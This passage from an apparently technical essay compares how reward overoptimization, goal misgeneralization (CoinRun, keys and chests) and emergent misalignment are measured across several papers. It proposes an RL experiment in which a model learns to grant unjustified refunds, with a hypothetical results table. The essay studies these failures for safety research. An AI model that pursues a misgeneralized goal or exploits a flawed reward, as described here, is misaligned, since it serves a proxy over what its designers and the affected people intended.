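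| Reward or loss curves | Proxy and gold reward | Reward | Doesn't apply | Reward, for the maths task only | Loss |
| Results at intermediate checkpoints | Yes | Reward only | Rates for 2 to 32 examples | Not in paper for misalignment | Loss during training |
| Weight norms | Not in paper | Not in paper | Zero | Not in paper | Not in main text |

We can't infer how common these gaps are in the field from five papers picked to illustrate five cases. But the five do show that a paper can report its inputs carefully and still leave out how far the model moved. Kaczér and colleagues list almost every setting needed to repeat their runs, down to the random seed, but not the KL that any of the runs reached. Their software must have calculated it in the penalised runs, since the penalty is a multiple of it. The formula for the penalty also leaves the direction of the KL unclear.

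Leaving out the achieved value also makes their results harder to interpret. Besides KL, they tried penalising the distance between the original and fine-tuned models' internal activations, at five strengths from 0.01 to 1. Broad misalignment hardly changed. After training on bad legal advice, for example, it was 25.3% without the penalty and 26.8% with the strongest one. Distance between activations may have little to do with misalignment, or the penalty may have been too weak to reduce that distance. Reporting the distance with and without the penalty would distinguish between these explanations.

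Gao and colleagues report the most about behaviour. They also plot the fraction of updates that PPO clipped, which indicates how often the algorithm's built-in limit on policy changes was active. But their policies started from GPT-3 models that OpenAI hasn't released, so outsiders can't compute a weight norm or repeat a run from the same checkpoint.

The most useful result missing from the paper by Langosco and colleagues is a test of the CoinRun agent's goal at several points in training. They seem to have done something like this for another game, in which an agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens. The agent was trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key increased its reward. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. The appendix plots the agent's average reward over training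 and compares its reward in the two versions. A similar plot for CoinRun, with a count of missed coins, would show when the agent began to pursue the wrong goal.

The comparison of learning-rate schedules by Zhang and colleagues also gives an idea of how many test questions are needed to locate an onset. With 24 questions about harmful topics, runs with lower loss scored up to 14.4 points out of 100 higher on alignment than runs with higher loss. With 320 questions, the largest such difference was 1.5 points, and the correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84. Someone who measured an onset with only 24 questions could easily mistake noise for the start of failure.

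### What released weights could add

Researchers could fill many of these gaps by releasing the trained weights. For a fine-tuned language model, anyone could then estimate the KL in either direction on any prompts. If the model was fine-tuned with an adapter, this doesn't require a second copy, because switching the adapter off restores the original model.

Weight norms would be equally easy to compute, but the calculation has to include the scaling factor that training software applies to an adapter's update BA before adding it to the weights. This factor is ordinarily a setting α divided by the adapter's rank. Kaczér and colleagues used an α of 64 and a rank of 32, which would ordinarily give a factor of 2, but they chose a variant that divides α by the square root of the rank, which gives 11.3. Leaving out the factor would therefore underestimate the distance more than elevenfold.

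Researchers could use the CoinRun agent's saved weights to compute the entropy of its choices, which would replace the upper limit on KL with an actual value. To measure how far the weights moved during training, they would also need the initial random weights. If nobody kept those, training a new agent would take about 30 hours on a V100, a graphics processor from 2017.

Researchers could measure how much 16 bad examples shift the answers of Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Next, because both models are open and the in-context experiments changed no weights. They can't do the same for Gemini 3 Pro, which showed the largest effect, unless Google provides the probabilities of whole answers.

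To find out when a failure began, researchers have to save checkpoints during training, or at least test the model along the way, because they can't tell from the final weights.

### An experiment that measures both failures

A direct comparison needs the same starting model, optimizer and training algorithm throughout. The following design trains a public language model of about 7 billion parameters with reinforcement learning to answer customers who want a refund. The prompt contains the shop's refund policy and the customer's message. The gold reward uses fixed rules to check whether the decision follows the refund policy and whether the reply gets the order and the amount right. Fixed rules are better than a learned scorer here because the model could overoptimize against one even in the control group.

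| Group | Reward in training | Requests in training | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | A small reward model | Some qualify for a refund | Gold reward peaks and then falls |
| Ambiguous goal | The gold reward | All qualify for a refund | Refunds for requests that don't qualify |
| Benign control | The gold reward | Some qualify for a refund | None expected |

The flawed-reward group differs from the control only in having a worse reward. The ambiguous-goal group differs only in its requests, which are limited to those where "follow the policy" and "grant the refund" lead to the same decision. If a model in this group learns to grant refunds, it will write an accurate, polite reply that gives money to someone who isn't entitled to it.

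The intended goal has to be clear before training starts. In one of the mazes built by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape. The written refund policy makes the intended goal clear. Checking the order and the amount distinguishes a wrong goal from confusion, as the definition of goal misgeneralization requires.

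At every checkpoint, the researchers would record all five measures and test the model on a fixed set of new requests, half of which don't qualify for a refund. About 400 replies to requests that don't qualify would usually be enough to tell a 5% rate of wrong refunds from a 10% rate. The onset of the wrong goal would be the first checkpoint where this rate exceeds the control group's by a margin chosen in advance and stays above it. Training each group with several random seeds would show how much the onset varies, which Kaczér and colleagues couldn't tell from single runs.

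The results might look like this hypothetical table.

| Measure | Wrong goal appears | Gold reward peaks | Onset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 150 | 400 | 0.38 |
| Examples, with a batch size of 64 | 9,600 | 25,600 | 0.38 |
| KL divergence | 12 nats | 9 nats | 1.33 |
| Parameter distance (arbitrary units) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Reward gained, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.50 |

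The wrong goal would count as low-pressure on four measures and high-pressure on KL. The four measures aren't all independent, since steps and examples must give the same ratio when the batch size is the same. The ratio for reward is also less reliable than the others, because the two groups train on different rewards. The control group would help explain why KL differs. If its KL had also reached 12 nats by step 150, most of the movement would come from learning to write refund replies rather than from the wrong goal.

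The main risk is that the model never learns the wrong goal. A pretrained model can already read a policy, and the ambiguous group's training doesn't penalize it for continuing to do so. A long, complicated policy would make "grant the refund" the easier rule to learn, and a few trial runs would show whether that is enough. The three groups also wouldn't test for emergent misalignment. A fourth group could fine-tune the same model on bad advice, with a control trained on good answers to the same questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* matches most of its runs this way, and its benchmark excludes test questions from the training domain. The fourth group should also do this, so that more bad advice on the same subject doesn't count as broad misalignment.

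The amount of compute needed seems manageable. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that 100 fine-tuning runs of 6,000 examples each take about 80 hours on one A100 GPU. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per run because the model has to generate every reply, but their whole study took about 1,000 GPU-hours, excluding preliminary experiments.

Studies of a single failure could make such comparisons possible by reporting a few more figures:

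- the exact starting checkpoint, and for an adapter, its rank and scaling factor
- gradient steps, batch size, learning-rate schedule, unique examples and number of passes
- KL from the starting policy, with its direction, the prompts and the average length of the replies
- the Euclidean norm of the weight change and of the original weights
- average reward or held-out loss before and after training, on the same prompts
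- the failure rate at several checkpoints, for the model and a benign control

Most of this is already in the training logs or takes a few lines of code to compute. Measuring the failure rate at several checkpoints takes the most work, since each checkpoint needs hundreds of judged answers, but an onset ratio can't be computed without it.

### If pressure is not one quantity

One might object that no experiment can compare amounts of optimization pressure, because no such quantity exists. Steps, nats and points of reward are different things, and we would expect the reversals above if "pressure" were a loose name for all of them.

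Optimization pressure probably isn't a single quantity, but some runs can still be compared. Size isn't a single quantity either, yet a van that is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a car is bigger than the car, and we can say so without deciding how many kilograms equal a metre. Likewise, a run that scores higher on all five measures has undergone more pressure. If the measures disagree, the two runs have no overall order, and the comparison should give the result for each measure.

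In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, all five measures show more optimization pressure for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n sampling when both reach the same modest gold reward early in optimization, provided that we don't count the responses best-of-n draws as examples. Reinforcement learning needed more KL and a larger rise in proxy reward to reach that gold reward. It also took gradient steps, used training prompts and changed the weights, while best-of-n does none of these.

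If the five measures were unrelated, they would all rank two runs in the same order only one time in 16. Such agreement should be much more common within one set-up, because longer training usually raises several of the measures together. This is another reason to study both failures in the same model. Agreement should also include the reward, because random noise in the weights can raise KL and parameter distance.

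By this standard, we can't yet say that in-context misalignment involves less pressure than CoinRun. It is lower on steps, examples and parameter distance. On KL, the in-context case has only a lower bound and CoinRun has only an upper bound, so either could be higher. Measurements on an open model and a saved CoinRun agent could settle which KL is higher, but the in-context case would still have no reward to compare.
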